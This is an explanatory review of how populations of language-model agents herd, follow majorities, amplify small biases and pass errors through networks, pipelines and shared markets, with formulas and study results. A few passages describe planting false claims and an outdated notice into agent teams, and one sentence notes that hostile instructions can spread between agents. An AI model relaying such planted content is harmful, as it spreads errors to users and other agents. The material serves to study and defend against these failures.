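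A high divergence could just mean that agents who see counts have different but predictable tastes. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues compared the eight worlds with one another. Their measure of unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Multiplying it by 24 (half the number of songs) gives the proportion of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match another world. That proportion is about 57% under strong influence, compared with about 7% for two random halves of the independent world.

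The worlds in each condition had the same model, songs and procedure, so the differences between them came from chance events that the counts then amplified. The choices of the first 30 agents, about 4% of a world, were usually a better guide to later choices than the preferences of independent agents were:

| Population under strong influence | Correlation of song shares with the independent world | Correlation of later agents' shares with those of the first 30 |
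|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

For Gemma 3 4B, the choices of the first 30 agents almost determined the result, and the model's independent preferences barely helped predict it. Early choices predicted the result better than independent preferences did for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 under weak influence. People showed this pattern only under strong influence.

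### Whether the herd recovers

A bad early lead matters less if later agents correct it. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. From the earlier half to the later, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

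Language models showed no consistent correction. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The researchers note that correction might still occur in a longer sequence, and they expect it when agents' own preferences are strong compared with the crowd's influence.

Changing the settings did not remove the herding. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 slightly increased the average divergence of the non-reasoning models, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four reduced the average divergence across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent can recommend only songs it has picked to read, so popularity helps a song both when agents choose what to read and when they judge it. A system that retrieves a few candidates and then evaluates them has a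 similar limit, because it can choose only from what it retrieved.

### More capable models

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on several benchmarks. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, which fell just short of statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to the independent world, the correlations were −0.73 and −0.72, respectively.

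These correlations come from 13 models and don't establish that capability is the cause. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, which concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs even when the agents chose independently. Their preferences may therefore have been firmer and harder for the counts to change. GPT-5 nano is an exception, a reasoning model that diverged more under strong influence than some models without reasoning.

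Lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction either. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but warn that it could increase if tasks get harder and agents can also persuade or reward one another.

Making a model ignore its peers is not an obvious solution to herding, because the peers are sometimes right. Hashemi and colleagues cite work by Hussain and Nielbo on 23 models, in which measures that helped a model resist wrong peers generally made it less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on some questions, but the trade-off remained on others.

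### Limits of the song experiment

The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People in Music Lab listened to songs, while the agents read lyrics. People chose how many songs to try and which to download, while the agents always tried four and made recommendations. In one of the two human experiments, the songs appeared in a grid instead of a list. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and only a matched experiment with people could show whether they do.

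People tend to pick songs near the top of a list, even when the order is random, but most of the models picked almost evenly from all 48 positions. When the most popular songs are listed first, some of the apparent herding among people may therefore come from a habit of choosing from the top. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this by listing the least popular songs first.

Every population used a single model, and its agents differed only in their personas. A mixture of models might herd less, or might follow whichever model acted first. The agents also had no incentive to be accurate, and there is no correct choice of song. The experiment therefore shows that agents who see one another's choices choose differently from independent agents, and that their choices vary from run to run, but it does not show that they choose worse.

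### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied majority-following by having agents choose between two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", to remove other reasons for preferring one. Half the agents started with each opinion. The simulation then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions, and asked which it wanted to support.

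They measured the *response function*, the probability that an agent takes an action given what it sees of the others. Let m be the proportion of agents with the first opinion minus the proportion with the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For nine of the ten models they compared, a single curve fitted well:

probability of choosing the first opinion = (1 + tanh(b × m)) / 2

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and b measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When b is 0, each choice is a coin toss, and when b is very large, agents almost always join the majority.

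A small lead grows only if b is above 1. Suppose the split is 52% to 48%, so m is 0.04. If b is 2, the next agent chooses the majority opinion 54% of the time, which pushes the split towards 54% to 46% and then further. If b is 0.5, the next agent chooses it only 51% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink.

The growth stops where the split reproduces itself, at m = tanh(b × m). Solving this equation shows that a value just above 1 produces a majority but nothing like unanimity:

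| b | Stable split | Agents in the minority, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50:50 | 500 |
| 1.2 | 83:17 | 171 |
| 2 | 98:2 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 99.9:0.1 | about 1 |

When the group is nearly unanimous, each agent still picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2b), so the expected number of dissenters among N agents is N × e^(−2b). That number falls below one when b exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If b is above this threshold, the group soon reaches unanimity by chance, but if b is below it, the time needed grows exponentially with group size.

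In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, b fell as the group grew, so groups above a critical size were very unlikely to reach unanimity. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues did not reach the critical size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with 1,000 agents.

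More capable models followed the majority more strongly here, but less strongly in the song experiment. This may be because the song agents could judge the lyrics, while these agents had only one another's choices to go on. A more capable model may be better at detecting a majority but rely on it less when it has other evidence. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

The names of the options also affect which one models choose. When the options were "yes" and "no", models strongly favoured "yes". De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless names and swapped them at random to cancel out the remaining preferences, but nobody would do this in a real deployment.

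### Reading a long list of opinions

Itkin measured b again for six models and proposed an explanation for the critical size. In the formula, whether a majority can form depends on b, not on the number of agents. A group can therefore be too big to form a majority only if b falls below 1 as the list gets longer. Itkin argues that b falls because some models read long lists imprecisely.

Three results support this. All the models recognised a clear majority of 75% to 25% at every group size, and the only majorities that became harder to detect as lists grew were slight ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline. GPT-4o's decline disappeared when Itkin added the totals for each opinion to its prompt.

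But GPT-4o also showed no decline when Itkin asked which opinion was more common rather than which it wanted to support. Itkin takes this as evidence that the added totals did not work merely by lengthening the prompt. It also means that GPT-4o could read the long list when asked to count. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found that simple counting results did not differ much between models or list lengths, and they attribute the decline to the social setting and the prompt. A more cautious reading of both papers is that some models can count a long list but do so less reliably when asked for their own opinion.

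Itkin's critical sizes are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Itkin estimates about 900 agents for GPT-4o, compared with 80 in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gap arises because Itkin defines the critical size as the size at which b falls to 1 and the majority disappears, whereas the earlier figure is the size at which unanimity becomes unlikely. DeepSeek's b stayed at about 1.9, so Itkin gives it no critical size. By the formula, about 97% of a large DeepSeek population would agree, but unanimity would become unlikely above about 45 agents. Itkin also says the new measurements overestimate b in small groups and does not claim to match the earlier values.

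For an operator, the experiment with totals matters more than the exact sizes, because adding a vote count to a page could make a large, divided population converge with no change to the model.

### Biased groups of unbiased agents

Agents can herd without seeing the whole population. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* studied agents that meet only in pairs. In each meeting, both agents choose one of two words at the same time. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and knows nothing about the rest of the population.

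An agent that remembers at most five meetings can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers recorded each model's word probabilities in every state, which let them simulate thousands of agents without calling the model again. They report that these simulations closely agreed with direct runs. The agents in the large populations are therefore surrogates that choose words using the stored probabilities for their current memory.

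The study covered four models and eleven word pairs, chosen because models often treat the two words in each pair unequally. Even in groups of 24, interaction strengthened some preferences, reversed others and created new ones.

Groups of GPT-4o agents developed a preference that the agents did not show individually. With an empty memory, agents chose "White" and "African" about equally often, but groups settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and essentially always with 1,000.

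How can unbiased agents produce a biased group? An empty memory reveals only the first choice, and agents may respond unequally to what happens afterwards. Suppose that, for every ten agents who switch from word A to word B, eleven switch from B to A. The first choices are evenly split, but the number of agents using A now follows a random walk with a slight upward drift. Starting from an even split among N agents, the probability that A wins is:

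P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + (10/11)^(N/2))

This is 62% for 10 agents, 99.2% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Chance can easily overcome a slight drift in a small group, but it rarely does in a large one. The agents in this calculation are much simpler than those in the study, but in both cases a bias too small to notice in a pair can decide the result for a thousand.

A test with the wrong number of agents can even get the direction of a preference wrong. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The result also depends on the model. All four models had nearly the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

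The study uses "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. Each population again consisted of one model, any agent could meet any other, and agents chose between two words. In a version where agents also gave brief reasons, new biases still appeared and grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversals do too. Hashemi and colleagues cite similar findings from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), in which populations became trapped in states that went against their members' own preferences.

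### Predicting the outcome of a run

Testing an isolated instance fails in all of these cases because it leaves out how the instance responds to other agents. An evaluator can measure that response without running a population, by showing one instance many invented histories or vote counts. The evaluator then has to work out how a population of such instances would behave.

A mean-field model can do this. For the word game, it tracks the proportion of agents in each memory state. If xₖ is the proportion in state k, then:

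rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + sum over all i and j of xᵢ × xⱼ × Pₖ(i, j)

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The population can settle wherever all the rates are zero. Usually the only resting points that matter are full agreement on one word or the other. The researchers then check whether each is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

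For most combinations of model and words, either only the favoured word is stable or both words are. If both are stable, the outcome depends on the population's starting state. Agents that start with empty memories may always settle on one word, but the same agents could settle on the other if they started with a long history of using it. For two pairs of words, large Llama populations never reached agreement, and the mean-field equations correctly predicted that too.

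Whether a mean-field model can also predict the outcome of a particular run depends on the size of the group and on any bias in the response. In the word game, it can do so above the critical size, because every run that reaches agreement settles on the same word. Early chance events may lead smaller groups to either word, so the model can't predict which one a given run will reach. In De Marzo and colleagues' game, the two opinions are interchangeable and even a very large population is equally likely to settle on either, so the average over many runs matches almost none of them, as with the choice between two file formats.

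When early choices decide the outcome, a whole run counts as one observation, just as a single case does when instances share a cause of failure. In the investment example, a quarter of sequences settle on the wrong choice, but an evaluator who runs eight sequences still has about a 10% chance of seeing all eight settle on the right one. The evaluator needs eleven separate sequences for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong cascade.

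## How errors spread through networks and chains of agents

In many systems, an agent sees only what a few others send it, such as posts from the accounts it follows or the output of the previous agent in a chain. An error must therefore spread from one agent to the next, unlike in herding on a public count, where all agents see the same number. How far the error spreads depends on which agents read which others and how readily each accepts what it reads.

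### The branching number

The *branching number*, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If R is 0.5, a first failure causes half a failure on average, which causes a quarter of a failure, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The sum is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit and a cascade can reach much of the system, although it may still die out early by chance.

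Power engineers use the same number for blackouts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) defines it as the average number of "children" outages per parent outage, and notes that outages always die out eventually when this average is below 1.

A single cascade can be much smaller or larger than the average total. The table below uses a Poisson distribution for the number of failures each failure causes, which suits a case where many agents could each fail with a small probability.

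| R | First failure causes no others | Average total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of a cascade that never dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 30 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 33% | no limit | no limit | 18% |
| 2 | 14% | no limit | no limit | 80% |

When R is 0.9, more than half of cascades stop after one or two failures, though the average cascade has ten. An operator who had seen only a few cascades might conclude that failures barely spread.

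The formula assumes that there are always more agents left to fail, as does *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009). In the example of a thousand instances in teams of ten, the first failure causes nine others, and the cascade then stops because the team has no agents left. The formula also assumes that failures spread like the branches of a tree, never reaching an agent by two routes. *Analysis of the impact degree distribution in metabolic networks* (2011) calls this a limitation because real metabolic networks generally contain cycles. Teams of agents that read one another's messages also contain cycles.

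Another assumption is that every failure is equally likely to spread. If some types of agent spread failures more than others, the modeller can give each type its own numbers. Suppose a supervisor's failure causes two worker failures on average, and a worker's failure causes 0.3 supervisor failures. Two steps multiply the number of failures by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which averages √0.6, or about 0.77, per step, so cascades die out. A modeller who used the simple average of 2 and 0.3, which is 1.15, would wrongly conclude that they grow. In general, the average growth factor per step is the largest eigenvalue of the table that lists how many failures each type of agent causes in each type.

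### Thresholds

The branching formula also assumes that each failure spreads independently, but an agent may ignore an error from one contact and copy it when three contacts make it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices, such as whether to join a riot, whose costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

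Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts the riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Raising the second person's threshold from 1 to 2 stops the riot at the first person, though it raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

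In 2002, Duncan Watts applied thresholds to networks, with each agent acting once the proportion of its own contacts who have acted reaches its threshold. An agent with k contacts is *vulnerable* if its threshold is at most 1/k, so that one active contact is enough to set it off. *Local cascades induced global contagion* lists Watts's other types as innovators, who act without prompting, and stable agents, who need more than one active contact. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* explains that a few initially active agents can set off a global cascade only if vulnerable agents form a connected cluster covering a substantial part of the network.

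A small example network has six agents, with links A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and E–F. Each agent acts when at least 40% of its contacts have acted. D has three contacts, so it needs two of them to act first. The other agents are vulnerable, meaning that one contact is enough to trigger them, because they have only one or two contacts each.

If A acts first, B follows and then C. Only one of D's three contacts (33%) is now active, so D does nothing and the cascade ends with three agents. If E acts first, F follows, because E is one of its two contacts. Two of D's three contacts are then active, so D joins, followed by C, B and A.

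A cascade that starts from A, B or C always ends with three active agents, and one that starts from D, E or F always ends with six. A model based on the average agent, which has two contacts and is vulnerable, would predict that everyone acts every time.

Watts also derived a condition for a cascade from one seed in a large random network. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives a formula for the tipping point that is equivalent to setting this branching number to 1:

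R = sum over k of k(k − 1) × v(k) × P(k) / z

P(k) is the proportion of agents with k contacts, z is the average number of contacts, and v(k) is the chance that an agent with k contacts is vulnerable. The factor k is included because a cascade reaches agents with many contacts more often. The factor k − 1 is the number of other contacts an agent with k contacts can influence once the cascade reaches it.

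In the six-agent network, four agents have two contacts each, so R is (2 × 1 × 4/6)/2, or 0.67. A and D add nothing to R, because A has no further contacts and D isn't vulnerable. An error from a single seed would therefore die out in a large random network with the same mix of agents. It can still reach all six agents here because E and F are contacts of each other and influence D together, which the tree assumption rules out. With a threshold of 30%, D becomes vulnerable too, R rises to 1.17, and an error that starts at any agent reaches all six.

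Differences between agents can make a network more or less stable. According to *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks*, Watts found that networks were more stable when agents had unequal numbers of contacts, but less stable when they had unequal thresholds.

### Measuring the response contact by contact

Threshold models assume a rule for how people respond to their contacts. With a language model, researchers can measure this response instead. Baumann and Starnini did this with Mistral 7B. They prompted it to act as a social-media user trying to maximise engagement, and gave it a post along with the information that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. The model then output yes or no for whether to reshare the post.

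They used four posts: two against migration, one for defunding the police and one for gun rights. For each post, they repeated every combination of m and k 200 times, for agents with up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries.

The agents had no fixed threshold for sharing a post, either as a proportion or as a number of contacts who had shared it. When an agent saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post, the probability that it shared the post too was at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of 100 contacts share it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once 28% to 34% of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts did so at 8% to 12%.

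The choice of post affected sharing most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the model shared the gun-rights post with probability 0.82 and each of the other posts with probability at most 0.23.

Baumann and Starnini then ran full simulations with 1,000 agents on three types of network: a sparse random network with an average of two contacts per agent, a denser one with an average of five, and a "hub" network in which a few agents have very many contacts. Each run began with some randomly chosen agents sharing the post. Each remaining agent decided whether to share it every time another of its contacts did, and the run ended when a round produced no new sharers.

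On the sparse network, Watts's formula gives a branching number of 0.79 for the gun-rights post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. Only the gun-rights post's reach jumped suddenly, to about 73% of agents, once roughly 1.6% of them started by sharing it. A branching number below 1 rules out a global cascade only when the starting group is vanishingly small, because with a larger group some agents see several sharers at once.

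### Predicting the cascade

The prediction takes three steps:

1. An agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does. If f(m, k) is the chance of sharing at one decision, the chance of having shared by the time m contacts have is 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)). With chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at the first three decisions, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64.
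2. Let q be the chance that a link leads to an agent who has shared. That agent either started with the post or saw enough of its other contacts share it, and each of those contacts has also shared with probability q. This gives an equation with q on both sides. The cascade stops at the smallest solution.
3. The value of q gives the expected number of sharing contacts for each type of agent, and so the proportion of the whole network that shares.

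This is a mean-field model, but it keeps track of how many contacts each agent has. To see what happens without that information, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over every number of contacts that occurred in the network. They also tried giving every agent the response measured with 155 contacts, as if they had tested the model in one large group. On the hub network, the proportion of agents that had to start with a post before it reached half the network was:

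| Source of the agents' responses | Starting proportion needed |
|---|---|
| Full language-model simulations | 5.6–14.7%, depending on the post |
| Measured response for each number of contacts | 4.4–13.3% |
| Average over numbers of contacts | at most 1% |
| Response with 155 contacts, matched by proportion | at most 0.5%, the smallest tested |
| Response with 155 contacts, matched by count | not reached at up to 30% |

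The average does badly here because it gives each contact count the same weight, regardless of how many agents have that many contacts. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the hub network but 94% of the weight in the average. Weighting each contact count by its number of agents reduced the typical error across posts and networks but did not remove it.

Baumann and Starnini also derived the error from ignoring the number of contacts. For small differences between the true and averaged responses, it has the form:

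error in final size ≈ D + s × E / (1 − G′)

D is the error in how often agents share if their contacts' behaviour stays the same. E is the error in the chance that a link leads to a sharer, before any knock-on effects, and s converts this error into a proportion of agents. Each extra link to a sharer produces an average of G′ further such links, so 1/(1 − G′) is the same sum as for the branching number. An error E of 0.01 becomes 0.02 when G′ is 0.5, but 0.20 when G′ is 0.95, so small errors again matter most near a tipping point.

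D and E are weighted sums of the differences between the two responses. The weights are largest for the situations that the cascade produces, so the error can go in either direction. Averaging overpredicted the spread in most cases. But on the sparse network it underpredicted the gun-rights cascade by up to half the population, because it assigned a 0.45 probability of sharing, instead of 0.82, to an agent with one sharer among three contacts.

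The error was zero when every agent had the same number of contacts, and it grew as the numbers became more unequal. No correction factor based on the network alone would work, because the error differed between posts by a factor of about two on the same network, even when responses depended about equally on the number of contacts. The approximation was mostly accurate to within 20% when the two predicted cascades stayed close together, but it failed on the hub network, where they were far apart.

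Baumann and Starnini say they expected the match with the full simulations. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measured response described them almost completely. The stronger finding is that leaving out one of those numbers ruined the forecast. Agents in a real deployment also have memories, different instructions and the text of what their contacts wrote, and any of these could matter as much as the omitted number. The study covers only one model, one prompt and artificial networks with few closed loops.

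### How an error becomes a premise

Agents in a work pipeline use the previous agent's output as the starting point for their own work, so a later agent can do its own step perfectly and still produce a wrong result.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, for example, Akshit Anchan and Nayonika Sen had a 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, keep the running balance of a ledger. A new agent took over after every five transactions, starting from a short note its predecessor had written. Some transactions were fees, calculated as a percentage of the current balance.

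The agents got 7% of fees wrong in the first ten transactions and 72% after the fiftieth. When the balance before the fee was correct, their error rate stayed about the same, with 5 of 91 early fees wrong and 3 of 55 late ones. When the balance was already wrong, 283 of 340 late fees were wrong too. A test of one agent with a correct balance would therefore show an error rate of about 5% and miss most of the errors that occur over a long run of transactions.

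Good communication does not prevent this. In a separate test of the notes, the agents passed on the balance they had reported in 99 or 100 of 100 cases. If that balance is wrong, the agent passes on the error, and the next agent has only the last twelve transactions to check it against.

### Chains, stars and meshes

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how one false claim spreads through a team. Let sᵢ be the chance that agent i currently relies on the claim. In each round:

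next sᵢ = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − product over upstream agents j of (1 − β × sⱼ)]

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading it from one upstream agent, and δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it. If β is 0.4 and three upstream agents repeat the claim, an agent that reads them adopts it with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts growth if β × ρ is greater than δ. The number ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom. Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to teams of five agents by giving one agent a random code word and tracking which others repeated it. The eigenvalues below follow from the shapes of the teams:

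| Team of five | Fitted β | Fitted δ | ρ | β × ρ | Agents repeating the word at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent reads the one before | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Star: a hub exchanges messages with each of the others | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh: everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

A branching number below 1 gives little protection in a short chain, which is why the word reached nearly every agent in this one. The branching number shows only whether an error can keep growing indefinitely, which is impossible without loops. An error needs just four successful transfers to reach all five agents. If each transfer succeeds 92% of the time, the expected number of affected agents is 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴, or about 4.3 out of five, even without repeated attempts.

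The fitted β also varies from 0.37 to 0.92, although it is supposed to describe the agents, not the shape of the team. This may be because the model treats each message as an independent attempt. If an agent ignores a claim from one colleague, it may well ignore the same claim from three others, which would make β look smaller in a mesh. Longer message histories could have the same effect. A β measured in a chain may therefore not carry over to a mesh, much as Baumann and Starnini's responses did not carry over between numbers of contacts. The curves fit closely, but each has two adjustable parameters and only four data points. Repeating a code word is also not the same as believing a claim.

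In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues built agent teams with six popular frameworks and put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer. In the sixth, LangChain, where the agents formed a chain, an average of 89% did.

These figures show what happens after an agent has firmly accepted an error, not how often agents accept one. When the researchers instead inserted plainly worded false claims into ordinary messages, the claims seldom reached the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT, another chain, where 47% of the claims reached the output on multi-step calculation problems. Hostile instructions can also spread between agents.

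The shape of the team affects how fast an error spreads and how much its starting point matters. The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time, reached every agent in the meshes within three steps, and spread suddenly in the stars once the hub accepted it. In two star-shaped teams, an error that started at the hub affected 100% of the system, while one that started with a worker affected 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If the hub and three workers in LangGraph were equally likely to make the first mistake, the average would be about 32%, which is far from both 100% and 9.7%.

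*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent changes the errors it receives, then combines those responses along the workflow. In its analysis, an error's spread depends on where it enters, which agents read which others' outputs, and which agent's output counts as the answer.

### Splitting long work between agents

Each transfer between agents can lose information or pass on an error. Giving the whole job to one agent avoids these transfers, but that agent has to work with an ever longer context, and models often make more mistakes as their context grows. Anchan and Sen's model compares these two risks.

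They measure each cost as a log-loss, −log(probability of success), so that losses from successive steps add up. Suppose each step adds k tokens (the word fragments that models read) to the context, and each extra token adds λ to the loss at a step. A fresh agent starts from a note of s tokens, and each transfer costs a further h in lost information. If a new agent takes over after every step, splitting the work is better when the number of steps exceeds:

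2(h + λs) / (λk)

In their illustration, k is 400, s is 300, h is 0.02 and λ is 0.000005. The formula gives 21.5, so one agent does better on jobs of up to 21 steps and a chain does better on longer ones. But changing agents after every step is wasteful. For long jobs, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five in this example. If a longer context doesn't cause more mistakes, λ is zero and splitting the work never helps.

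Anchan and Sen tested the model on their ledgers, leaving out fees because they depend so heavily on earlier errors. A single agent's failure rate rose from 2% per step with under 2,000 tokens of context to 68% with more than 36,000. From this curve and a separate measurement of the transfer cost, they predicted how often each system would process a whole ledger without a new error or a wrongly copied balance:

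| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | New agent every five: predicted | New agent every five: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Splitting the work gave better results at all three lengths, and each prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. The model predicted a crossover at ten transactions, but the shortest ledger had twenty, so the experiment didn't test it. The penalty for transfers is also uncertain. Its estimate was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are consistent with no penalty. The researchers settled the details of the analysis after finishing the runs, and the results come from one AI model on one task.

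Even the better system failed on most of the longer ledgers. Shorter contexts reduced new errors, but one early error was still enough to make the final balance wrong.

### Checking steps

A check between agents can stop an error before another agent builds on it. If the check catches a share c of the errors at each transfer, the branching number falls from R to R(1 − c). When R is 1.5, catching 40% of errors lowers it to 0.9, which gives an expected cascade of ten failures. Catching 60% lowers it to 0.6, and the expected cascade falls to 2.5 failures.

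This calculation assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the error. Suppose instead that the checker always recognises 60% of errors and never recognises the other 40%, perhaps because it and the agents it checks are missing the same document. The average branching number is still 0.6, but the errors the checker can't recognise continue to spread with a branching number of 1.5.

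Xie and colleagues built a check that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It returns contradictions to the sender for correction. It can either label uncertain claims and let them through, or verify them against outside evidence. They compared it with three alternatives in runs with planted false claims:

| Type of check | Final output free of the planted claim | Usable output free of the claim | Tokens per usable, clean output |
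|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim check, uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim check, uncertain claims from hubs verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim check, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Restrictions on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

Operators should also count finished jobs, because the checks in the last two rows often kept the false claim out of the final output but rarely left a usable result. Moving from labelling uncertain claims to verifying all of them nearly tripled the cost for a gain of five percentage points.

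Detecting the claim did almost nothing unless the check could also stop the message. With blocking and correction switched off, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no check, and the runs used more than four times as many tokens. The verification step relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it would probably work less well for an operator without a comparable source of evidence.

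The best place for a check depends on whether errors become harder to catch as they pass from agent to agent. If they don't, a single check at the end is best for the final output, because it covers every agent's errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that errors do become harder to catch, at least in pipelines that handle financial figures. The chance that a false statement escapes correction rose from 24.6% at the first transfer to 89.3% at the last.

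Suppose that three agents in a row each introduce an error in 5% of runs. With those escape rates, a check after the first agent catches an error in about 3.8% of runs. After the third agent, there are almost three times as many errors to catch, but a check there catches one in only about 1.5% of runs. This calculation may understate the value of the late check, since an error the third agent has just made could be as easy to catch as any other new error.

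Xie and colleagues also argue for early correction. They found that agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. That count would rise with any delay, so it shows that a late correction leaves more work to redo but not that agents become more resistant to correction.

Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context may share fewer of the original agent's mistakes than an agent reviewing its own work. If an agent fails 5% of the time and the checker catches 60% of failures and allows one retry, the failure rate falls to about 2.2%. If the checker shares the cause of the failure half the time, it catches only 30%, and the rate is about 3.6%. Anchan and Sen have not tested whether a fresh context makes that difference. A test would have to run the same checking prompt on the same work twice,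 once within the original conversation and once in a new one.

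## Interaction through shared markets and resources

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages or seeing one another's choices. An instance that sells shares lowers the price for every other holder, and one that submits a job lengthens the wait for everyone behind it. Other agents then respond to the new price or the longer wait.

When one instance acts in a shared market or uses a shared resource, the responses of other instances can amplify the original action or work against it. If a falling price leads other instances to sell, each sale makes further sales more likely. In a queue, each extra request makes joining less attractive, so instances do best when they spread out. In both cases, the group can do badly even if every instance follows a sensible rule and has correct information.

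### A fire sale

Suppose a thousand instances each manage $1 million of the same company's shares. Each follows a rule that cuts the value of its holding by 3% for every 1% fall in the price. The fall itself has already cut the value by 1%, so the instance sells the other 2%, or $20,000. Together the instances sell $20 million. Suppose also that every $40 million of selling lowers the price by 1%, and that bad news then lowers it by 2%:

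| Round | Fall in this round | Selling it triggers | Total fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 2% | $40 million | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | $20 million | 3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | $10 million | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.25% | $5 million | 3.75% |
| All later rounds | 0.25% | $5 million | 4% |

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the general formula:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

The loop gain κ is the further percentage fall in price that each 1% fall causes, which is 0.5 here. The total fall is given by the same sum as for the branching number, with price falls in place of failures. Since κ grows in proportion to the number of instances, 1,800 instances would turn the initial 2% fall into a 20% fall, and with 2,000 the sum would grow without limit. A single instance would increase the fall only to 2.001%, so testing one instance would make the rule look harmless.

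Multiplying one instance's response to the news by a thousand gives $40 million of selling, half the true total. A mean-field model that feeds the new price back into the rule gets the total right, because every instance follows the same rule and sees the same price.

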